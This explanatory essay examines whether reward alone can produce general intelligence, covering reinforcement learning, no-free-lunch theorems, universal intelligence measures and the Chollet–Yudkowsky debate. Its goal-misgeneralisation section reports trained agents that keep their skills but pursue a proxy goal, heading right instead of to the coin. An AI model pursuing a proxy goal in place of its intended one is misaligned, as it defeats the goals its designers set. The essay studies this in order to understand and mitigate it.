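# Can reward alone produce general competence? The debate over evolution, reinforcement learning and the claim that humans are "specialised at being human"

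## The question, the terms, and when a claim is true by definition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, which measures progress towards some goal. Training then increases the probability of behaviour that earned more reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go well, to control robots and to further train language models. In most of these cases they were training the program for a particular task.

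Some researchers hold that an agent trained only to maximise reward in one rich enough environment would acquire general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve, or learn to achieve, many different goals in many different settings. Their usual precedent is human evolution, which favoured whatever left more offspring and produced people who can do algebra. Others reply that evolution did not produce general intelligence, because humans are good at being human and at little else.

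That exchange mixes three separate claims. The first is that reward, in a rich environment, is enough for general competence. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed a version of this in 2021, called the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The second, which the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2017, is that human intelligence is specialised in being human, much as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. The third is that evolution resembles reinforcement learning closely enough for the history of life to be evidence about machines.

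A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks humans are narrow specialists might still expect reward to produce general competence, given an environment more varied than the one our ancestors had. Someone else might agree that evolution made humans general, but deny that we can learn anything from this about a program whose reward an engineer wrote. If the comparison with evolution fails, the sufficiency claim loses its best-known precedent, but it could still be true.

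### A corridor

In the standard vocabulary, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions with new observations. Even a robot's motors, an animal's muscles and the machinery that computes the reward count as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells and moves one cell left or right at each step. Reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An episode ends when the agent gets the reward or after twenty steps.

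A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each situation, the probability of each available action. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the right-hand end arrives on the fifth step, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it first takes one step left and then turns back, it arrives on the seventh step and its return is only 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The discount therefore makes the direct route best without a separate rule that rewards speed.

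Now suppose training has produced a policy that walks straight to the right. One could describe what the agent learned as "go right" or as "go to the reward". In the training corridor the two descriptions pick out the same behaviour. They differ once somebody moves the reward to the left-hand end:

| Policy | Return, reward at right end | Return, reward at left end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go right | 0.66 | 0 |
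| Go to the reward | 0.66 | 0.66 |

More training in the original corridor cannot separate them, because they earn the same number in every episode.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran essentially this experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran the course competently, but it mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal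 other than the one its training rewarded. In an ordinary failure to generalise, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible when it meets situations unlike those in training.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw scores can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

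More varied training helped a great deal, even when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could lie, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

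Rare exceptions may fail to correct the agent, for a mathematical reason. If the reward in the corridor is on the left in 2% of training episodes, "go right" averages 0.643, against 0.656 for "go to the reward". Real training stops near the best policy, and a process that stops within 0.02 of the best score could stop at "go right". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal ("go right") does badly by the true one. If training is only guaranteed to get within a certain margin of the best score, and the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than that margin, then some policy passes training and still pursues the proxy after deployment.

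The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. In CoinRun, training with 2% distinguishing levels was enough to avoid misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different objective avoids the problem. Under this objective, an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, which in the corridor means moving the reward to wherever the agent isn't going. Their guarantee assumes that the designer can train on the distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there. Existing methods only approximate this objective, and agents trained with them still misgeneralised in some of their experiments.

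When two goals earn the same reward in training, the learner's prior determines which one it pursues. A prior is whatever a learner assumes before it sees data, whether evolution, a designer or earlier training put it there. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to navigate a maze to a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its reward had favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from its prior. Anyone who claims that reward *alone* produces some ability has to say what the learner's prior contributed.

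### What "learned reward signal" can mean

Arguments about reward in humans and machines often turn on the phrase "learned reward signal", which people use for at least four different things.

The coin is a score from the environment. The game's code fixes its value before training starts, and training changes only the agent's behaviour. "Learned" is a loose word here, since it can only mean that the agent learned from the score.

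Many tasks have no ready-made score. For example, nobody can write a few lines of code that measure whether a summary is helpful. Engineers instead collect judgements from people or other programs and train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's output then serves as the reward. This reward is learned, so its predictions of those judgements can be wrong.

An agent may also learn its own estimate of future reward, which textbooks call a value function. In the corridor, the cell next to the reward has a value of 1, the cell before that 0.9, then 0.81, 0.73 and, for the starting cell, 0.66. The agent doesn't know these numbers at the start. It begins with guesses, and after each step it adjusts its guess for the cell it has just left:

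V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the guess for the cell the agent left, V(s′) is the guess for the cell it entered, r is the reward it just received, and α is a small number that sets how far each guess moves. Over many episodes, the reward's effect on the guesses spreads back from the end of the corridor to the start, and the guesses become predictions of reward. If the reward is moved, the predictions stay wrong until fresh experience corrects them. An agent's predictions and behaviour can also be directed at different goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that chose actions had learned to pursue a direction, while the part that estimated value had learned to value a place.

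Finally, there are inborn drives such as hunger and pain. An animal cannot observe its own evolutionary fitness, its success in leaving offspring, so fitness can't serve as a reward for learning within its lifetime. Evolution instead gave animals a liking for things that were linked to fitness in the past, such as certain tastes. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the genome sets up developmental programmes that build reward circuits in the brain, and experience refines those circuits. What an adult finds rewarding depends heavily on surroundings, though inborn rewards set strong limits.

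*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) contrasts AI research, where the engineer provides the reward function, with biology, where evolution ultimately explains reward. A popular alternative derives reward from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within safe bounds, but it still needs evolution to explain where those bounds came from.

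These meanings are easy to confuse. "People became intelligent by maximising reward" could mean that infants learn from hunger and pleasure, or that some lineages left more offspring than others. An infant feels hunger several times a day, but no organism learns by trial and error from a running count of its descendants.

### Survival of the fittest

A tautology is a statement that is true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Each side in the dispute over reward has accused the other of offering one. Biologists and philosophers had the same argument about natural selection decades earlier, and they made much more progress on it.

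The complaint is that explaining a species' survival by its fitness is circular if the only evidence of its fitness is that it survived. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by specifiable evidence, made this objection in 1972. As Philosophy Now quotes him, "there does not seem to be much difference, if any" between saying that survivors are the fittest and saying that survivors are survivors.

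*Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) reconstructs Popper's argument that natural selection is not testable. To test whether adaptation explains survival, a biologist needs a way to measure adaptation that does not rely on survival, and Popper thought this very hard to get. He also imagined explorers finding that life on Mars consists of exactly three species of bacteria. He argued that this would not refute Darwinism, because a Darwinian would say that only these three among the many mutants were well enough adapted, and would say the same if there were one species or none. Popper concluded that the theory does not really predict the variety of life, and so does not really explain it either. In 1974 he classed natural selection as a "metaphysical research programme", an untestable framework that scientists use to choose problems and to judge what a good solution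 would look like.

Sonleitner (1986) wrote *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?* against creationists who had quoted Popper as an ally. He showed that Popper accepted common descent as a well-tested theory and doubted only the testability of natural selection. Sonleitner adds that the phrase "survival of the fittest" was Herbert Spencer's. Darwin borrowed it for later editions of *On the Origin of Species* as another name for natural selection, and Popper mistakenly read the name as a definition.

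In 1978 Popper withdrew the charge that natural selection is a tautology. In the passage reprinted in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution* (2010), he argues that a tautology such as "All tables are tables" explains nothing, so the biologists who called natural selection a tautology could not also be right to credit it with enormous explanatory power. He now held that one can formulate the theory in a way that is far from tautological, is testable and has exceptions.

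According to Dolbeault, Popper conceded less than people usually say. The version that Popper called testable leaves out sexual selection, the process behind traits that win mates. Known cases of sexual selection refute that version, at least as a complete account. Popper still considered the broad version, which biologists actually use, hardly testable. Dolbeault's reading of Popper is the more convincing one, but calling a theory "hardly testable" is different from calling it "tautological". Popper treated testability as a matter of degree, and a theory that makes vague predictions is more testable than a tautology, which makes none.

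### Twins and lightning

In 1979, Mills and Beatty's *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* replied by changing the definition of fitness, and most philosophers of biology came to work with that reply. The paper defines an organism's fitness as the number of offspring it should be expected to leave, given its make-up and surroundings, rather than the number it does leave. Fitness is then a propensity, like sugar's tendency to dissolve in water, which sugar has even if it never gets wet.

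The example that philosophers use to bring this out is older than the definition. Michael Scriven described it in 1959: two identical twins live in the same place, lightning kills one of them, and the other goes on to have a family. Suppose that before the storm each twin had a 10% chance of leaving no children, a 50% chance of leaving two and a 40% chance of leaving four. The expected number for each is

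0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6

Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before it reproduces, and the other has four offspring. If fitness means the expected number of offspring, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. If it means the actual number, the survivor was fitter because lightning killed its twin. Every difference in the number of offspring would then be a difference in fitness by definition, and biologists could no longer distinguish selection from drift, which is change in a population due to chance.

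The new definition also makes claims about fitness testable. A biologist can predict, from what birds can see, that dark moths on soot-blackened bark will leave more offspring on average than pale ones, then release equal numbers of each and compare how they do. If pale moths did just as well over many trials, the prediction would be wrong. Fitness still has to do with survival, but the biologist estimates it from the moth's colour and the bark, before anyone knows which moths survived.

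Some philosophers find the repair incomplete. The paper *fitness as a function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points towards an explanation. That seems right. In the case of the moths, the explanation lies in the colour, the bark and the birds, and "fitness" summarises their combined effect. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, goes further and argues that evolutionary theory does not need to determine whether the twins were equally fit, because it is fundamentally about the fitness of traits such as dark colouring, not of single individuals. Either way, the theory is no longer circular, because observation can contradict a claim about a trait's expected effect on reproduction.

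### A test for empty claims

The same question works for any claim that somebody suspects of being empty. Once the terms are defined, what observation would count against it?

Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. It differs from the 2021 claim because it doesn't address whether reward would produce intelligence. Bowling and colleagues made the hypothesis precise in 2023. As Hamidi and Deacon report, they proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if a set of preferences obeys five axioms, so the hypothesis depends on conditions even though it can sound like a definition of "goal". The completeness axiom, for instance, requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes. The independence axiom requires, roughly, that mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse the preference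 between them.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals have some goals that violate these axioms, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival limit. The best policy under such a limit may be to forage on a random half of occasions, because always foraging is too dangerous and never foraging means starving. No single reward reproduces that goal, because any reward that makes the random mixture optimal makes always foraging equally good, even though it exceeds the risk limit. One can dispute whether animals have goals of this form, but with the axioms stated, the hypothesis rules something out, which a definition of "goal" would not.

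The sufficiency claim is true by definition if a "rich enough" environment means any environment in which reward produces general competence. Any failure would then mean only that the environment was not rich enough. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to describe the environment, the learner and its prior beforehand, and name the unfamiliar tasks on which the agent should then do well.

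The specialisation claim can be trivially true in much the same way. Every finite creature fails at some conceivable problem, so if "specialised" means only that, humans are specialised and so is anything anyone could build. The claim becomes testable if it specifies kinds of problem, far from those our ancestors faced, that people should be unable to learn to solve. If people learned to solve them, that would be evidence against the claim.

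Evolution and reinforcement learning both improve something by trial and error, and any two processes that do so are alike in some respect. The comparison becomes testable when its defenders say which similarity their argument depends on, such as how often feedback arrives or how much the learner knows at the start, and then check whether evolution and reinforcement learning share it.

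## The "no free lunch" theorem and attempts to measure generality

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to undermine the idea of general intelligence, because they show that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Chollet used them in 2017 to support his specialisation claim, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun later made a related point by counting possible functions.

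Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which is about search. Picture a row of closed boxes with a number in each. A searcher wants to find a low number and can open only a few boxes. A problem is one way of filling all the boxes, and a search method is a rule that picks the next box to open, given the numbers found so far. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

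Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

f is a problem, and the sum runs over every possible problem. The searcher opens m different boxes, and d lists the m numbers in the order they are found. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces exactly that list on problem f. The two sums are equal for every list, so any score that depends only on the numbers found has the same average over all problems for both methods.

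If every way of filling the boxes counts equally, the open boxes carry no information about the closed ones. For every way that matches what the searcher has seen and puts a 3 in the next box, there is another that also matches but puts a 7 there. So it makes no difference which box the searcher opens next.

This is true even of absurd methods. Averaged over all possible landscapes, moving downhill at each step is as good a way to find the highest point as moving uphill. Choosing at random does equally well, as do genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest. But one method might still beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it only slightly on many others.

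### Three berries

Wolpert had published similar theorems about learning from examples a year earlier. A case small enough to write out in full shows how such theorems work.

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, red, blue and black, and each is either edible or not. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules for which berries are edible. A learner finds out whether the red and blue berries are edible and has to guess about the black one. One learner always guesses that the black berry is like the blue one, and another always guesses the opposite.

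| Red | Blue | Black | "Same as blue" | "Opposite of blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Any learner, however clever, is right under exactly four of the eight rules. The rules come in pairs that agree about red and blue but disagree about black, such as the first two rows. Both rules in a pair give the learner the same evidence, so it makes the same guess under both and is right under exactly one. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time.

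The same counting applies to larger problems. With k possible labels and all rules equally likely, each label for an unseen input has probability 1/k, however many other inputs the learner has seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an example with 19 possible labels and 16 unseen inputs. About 288 quintillion rules fit the data, and exactly one in 19 of them assigns a given label to a given unseen input.

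Now suppose that berries tend to be alike, so that "all edible" and "none edible" are each three times as likely as any other rule. Those two rules have probability 3/12 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The "same as blue" learner is now right with probability

3/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 3/12 = 2/3

and the "opposite" learner with probability 1/3. Neither learner has changed. The first does better because its prior, that berries resemble each other, is true of this world.

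Unequal probabilities don't always help that learner. If the two likelier rules were yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, the "opposite" learner would be right two-thirds of the time. If they were yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no, every learner would still be right half the time, because knowing that red and blue berries are usually edible doesn't help predict whether black ones are.

### How much structure the world has

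Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point in general form. A method's expected performance is its average performance across problems, weighted by each problem's probability. A method therefore does well if it performs well on the problems that are likely in the world. Wolpert denies that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But he also denies that the unequal probabilities of real problems are enough to justify a particular method. One has to know which problems are more likely, as with the berries.

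Wolpert's best example is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who keeps the worst method instead does exactly as well as everyone else. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct problems on which this scientist wins, or to imagine anyone working this way. Everyone already assumes that some possible worlds are more likely than others.

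There is evidence that the bet is a good one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked at how far real data can be compressed. If someone picks a long string of yes/no labels at random, there is at most a 1 in 512 chance that any program ten or more bits shorter than the string can print it. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the real labels in most of their datasets far below their original size. They did this with neural networks that predict the labels well, storing the network and, in effect, a list of corrections. The compressed size includes the network itself.

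They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged the numbers into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks performed well enough, and were compressible enough, for the researchers to prove that the networks would generalise to new rows. Because the tables have no spatial structure, the biases built into the networks must be useful well beyond photographs.

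Wolpert had already replied to earlier work of this kind that a preference for simple explanations is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so its success is consistent with the theorems. He is right, and his answer reflects an old philosophical problem. The evidence that the world is regular comes from the past, and it won't persuade someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past. But that doubt counts equally against all learning, however narrow, so it gives no reason to think that a learner could master chess or berries but not a wide range of the problems that actually come up.

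Regularity also reduces the number of examples a learner needs. In the classic worst case, that number is comparable to the number of possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a bound that depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If a million inputs are possible but only a hundred ever occur, all equally often, the effective number of inputs is close to a hundred.

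### A score over all computable environments

If performance depends on which problems are likely, then anyone who wants to measure general intelligence has to choose a set of probabilities. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose them by simplicity. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with this formula:

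Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the score of an agent with policy π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they contain no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

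The weighting rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula that also fits the four numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard 10 as the intelligent answer. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all problems count equally, so it does not apply to their weighting. They could not have weighted all environments equally in any case, because there are infinitely many.

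Specialists score badly on this measure. Even if chess took only 20 bits to describe, which is far too few, a perfect chess program that earned nothing elsewhere would score 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. An agent that earned a reward of just 0.1 in a single 5-bit environment would score 0.1/32, about three thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

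That learner is easy to improve on. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner can't discover this because its table doesn't record its previous action, so an agent that remembers two steps does better. In another, the agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one on the way down. An agent that plans two steps ahead does better still. At the top is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. General intelligence increases by degrees from a random agent to AIXI, with no threshold at which an agent acquires it.

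Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank on this scale. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain processes sensory information and is therefore "quite specialised". They also wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Chollet makes a similar claim, but theirs is a guess about a defined quantity.

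Nobody can measure that quantity exactly, because no program can calculate K in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. An example from Legg and Hutter shows why the weights matter. A man points to twenty banknotes one after another, asking "Yes or no?", and hands over each note when you say yes. By the thirteenth note the intelligent answer is clearly yes, but he has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the person who says yes, because such a person does better on average. That is true only if worlds with simple patterns really are more common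 than worlds with nasty exceptions.

### Which machine runs the programs?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, in effect a choice of programming language. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That is harmless for many purposes, but in the formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

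Leike and Hutter (2015), the latter a co-creator of the measure, showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of weights can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. Suppose that in this environment an agent gets the maximum reward forever if its first action is to do nothing, and zero forever otherwise. One can choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total while every other computable environment keeps some weight. Agents that start by doing nothing then score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001, however capable they are elsewhere.

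Leike and Hutter extend the trick so that the environment punishes any departure from a chosen policy, at any step. They prove that for every policy a computer can carry out, including "never do anything", some choice of weights brings its score as close as you like to the highest possible. Some weights also make the original AIXI score almost zero while other agents score almost 1.

One could object that these machines are contrived and that a sensible measure would use a simple one. Legg and Hutter had anticipated the problem in 2007. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they reported that their simple agents kept roughly the same order under natural choices. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable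 answer. Another option is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and the rule would not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a rigged machine with a margin of 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

Leike and Hutter rightly conclude that the measure is relative to the machine, but that doesn't make every ranking arbitrary in practice. Nobody has shown that "do nothing" ranks near the top in any language people actually program in. One could write the environments in several ordinary languages and check whether the same agents score highest. If they did, the choice of machine would matter much less than the theorem allows.

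### Generality without capability

Legg and Hutter's score mixes how much an agent can do with how evenly it can do it. In 2021, a proposal in the journal Scientific Reports separated the two. It starts from a scale of difficulty, h, and a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks at each difficulty that the agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is high when the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. The formulas are

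capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

For example, take three agents facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

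All three have the same capability. The second might be a specialist that knows half of the subjects thoroughly and fails even easy questions in the rest. The measure detects this without anyone first dividing the tasks into subjects.

The researchers applied it to data on 496 people solving mazes; 48 people and 12 computer programs continuing series of letters; humans, macaques and six neural networks recognising objects; ten rats remembering smells; 419 programs classifying irises; and results from chess and video games. To compare tests with different scales, they rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, where an agent scores 0 if its success doesn't depend on difficulty.

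The letter series gave the clearest examples of capable specialists. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability because they could continue some very hard series, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series with other kinds of pattern. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 among people solving mazes, 0.36 among people continuing letter series and 0.92 for object recognition, though the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced the last figure. Greater capability rarely came with less generality. The one notable exception was the iris programs, and only under one of the two difficulty scales the researchers tried.

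That exception points to a weakness that is clearer in the rats' results. The rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had met before, up to 72 of them, and their generality scores were low because their success hardly depended on the number of smells. Low generality can be a sign of specialisation if the difficulty scale is sound, but the number of smells may only be a bad measure of difficulty for a rat, so these scores are poor evidence that rats are narrow specialists in certain smells. An agent that can do only the very easiest tasks, on the other hand, gets a perfect generality score, so high generality is a long way from general intelligence unless the agent is also capable.

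### General over which problems?

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from the no-free-lunch results that there is no such thing as general learning in the abstract. Any claim that a learner is general presupposes some distribution of tasks, and holds only relative to that distribution. This seems correct, and it rules out an agent that is better than chance at learning every conceivable rule. But general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require that. The fact that the berry learner can't be right under all eight rules doesn't stop a person from learning both chess and chemistry.

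Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, thinks that no single number can capture intelligence, although he accepts that one aspect of it, skill at achieving goals, can be quantified. That is the aspect that matters for the dispute about reward.

The distribution of tasks matters more. If the tasks are those that people set one another, humans will look very general, partly because humans chose the tasks. If they are all computable environments weighted by simplicity, nobody knows how humans would do. Two people could agree on exactly what humans can learn and still disagree about whether humans are general, because they have different distributions in mind.

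The sufficiency claim depends on the distribution too. An agent that learns from reward in one environment can do well in another only if the two share some structure and the agent's prior lets it use that structure. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out such overlap. Researchers have to train agents and test them elsewhere to find out how much structure a simulated world, for example, shares with the tasks people care about.

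## Chollet's 2017 claim that human intelligence is specialised in being human

Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, made the specialisation claim in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In it, he argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI could design a better one, and so on until AI was far beyond us. Chollet thinks this idea wrongly treats intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation. If intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, improving the brain alone won't achieve much.

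Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had helped develop the idea Chollet was attacking. In December 2017, MIRI published his answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, in which he quotes the essay at length and responds passage by passage.

### The octopus and the feral child

Chollet argues that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human." He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes from it that general intelligence doesn't exist and that a problem-solving method makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He adds that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised: Go programs play Go, image classifiers sort pictures into known categories, and an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

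He then imagines a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. Chollet suspects it would not learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes with expectations about its body, such as hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes in a head that moves. One reflex turns the eyes against each movement of the head, which keeps the view steady. Chollet thinks the brain needs such expectations before it can begin to control even a human body.

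Chollet argues that upbringing matters too. He writes that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language when they return, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. He also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually solve exceptionally important problems. He concludes that nobody can keep raising an agent's intelligence by improving only its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

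### Predicting coins

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the first step, calling the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem. Yudkowsky agrees that the theorem is true but thinks it has little bearing on a world with regularities, where some methods work much more widely than others. He illustrates this by ranking four ways of predicting coin flips.

At the bottom is a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession comes next. It starts by treating every possible frequency of heads as equally likely, and after M heads and N tails it gives

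P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and close to 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.

A standard way to score a predictor is to charge it −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to whatever happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. Yudkowsky compares the predictors only in words, but the scores are easy to work out. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed predictor loses on average

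0.07 × (−log₂ 0.73) + 0.93 × (−log₂ 0.27) ≈ 1.79 bits a flip

The lowest possible average loss on that coin is

0.07 × (−log₂ 0.07) + 0.93 × (−log₂ 0.93) ≈ 0.37 bits a flip

and Laplace's rule approaches it as the flips accumulate.

| Predictor | Bits lost per flip, 73% coin | Bits lost per flip, 7% coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 73% heads | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| Always 50% heads | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace's rule, in the long run | 0.84 | 0.37 |

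On the 7% coin, the fixed predictor does worse than one that knows nothing and learns nothing.

Laplace's rule has to learn the frequency, but this adds very little to its loss. If a hundred flips of the 73% coin give 73 heads, the fixed predictor loses 84.1 bits and Laplace's rule loses 87.3. If a hundred flips of the 7% coin give 7 heads, they lose 178.9 and 40.6 bits respectively. Building in the figure of 73% therefore reduces the loss by about 3 bits on the first coin and increases it by about 138 on the second.

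Yudkowsky ranks humans above Laplace's rule because they can spot patterns in the order of the flips. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a probability of 1/3 every time and goes on losing about 0.92 bits a flip. A person soon notices the pattern and loses almost nothing.

Solomonoff induction, at the top, is an ideal method of prediction based on every program that could have produced the data. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), discards the programs that the data contradict, and predicts according to the total weight of those that remain. Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times. If "print heads forever" takes 10 bits and "print a thousand heads, then tails forever" takes 20, because it also has to specify the number of heads, then the first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second. Solomonoff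 induction therefore gives another head a high probability.

No real computer could carry out this method. Its predictions also depend on the programming language, but this matters less than it does for Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because a predictor sees the next flip whatever it guessed. But an agent with badly chosen weights may never try the action that would correct it.

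The ranking answers the claim that general intelligence does not exist. All four predictors fail on some sequences, but Laplace's rule works on every biased coin, while the fixed predictor works on only one. Yudkowsky calls the order informal, and the human's place in it is the least certain. People tend to see patterns in random sequences, so many would probably predict a plain biased coin less accurately than Laplace's rule. Real creatures may not be as easy to rank as predictors chosen for the purpose.

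### People on the Moon

Yudkowsky's main example of human generality is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Our ancestors never had to deal with a vacuum, but the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to be useful there. An electron's charge is the same in both places and doesn't change from day to day, and scientific reasoning still works. Humans would fail in a universe where the future bore no relation to the past, but the real universe is not like that.

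The astronauts depended on rockets and suits that thousands of other people had designed using centuries of accumulated knowledge, and Chollet gives civilisation, rather than individual brains, most of the credit for such things. But whoever gets the credit, going to the Moon is far outside the problems that human ancestors faced. If "being human" includes that, it is hard to see what the phrase excludes.

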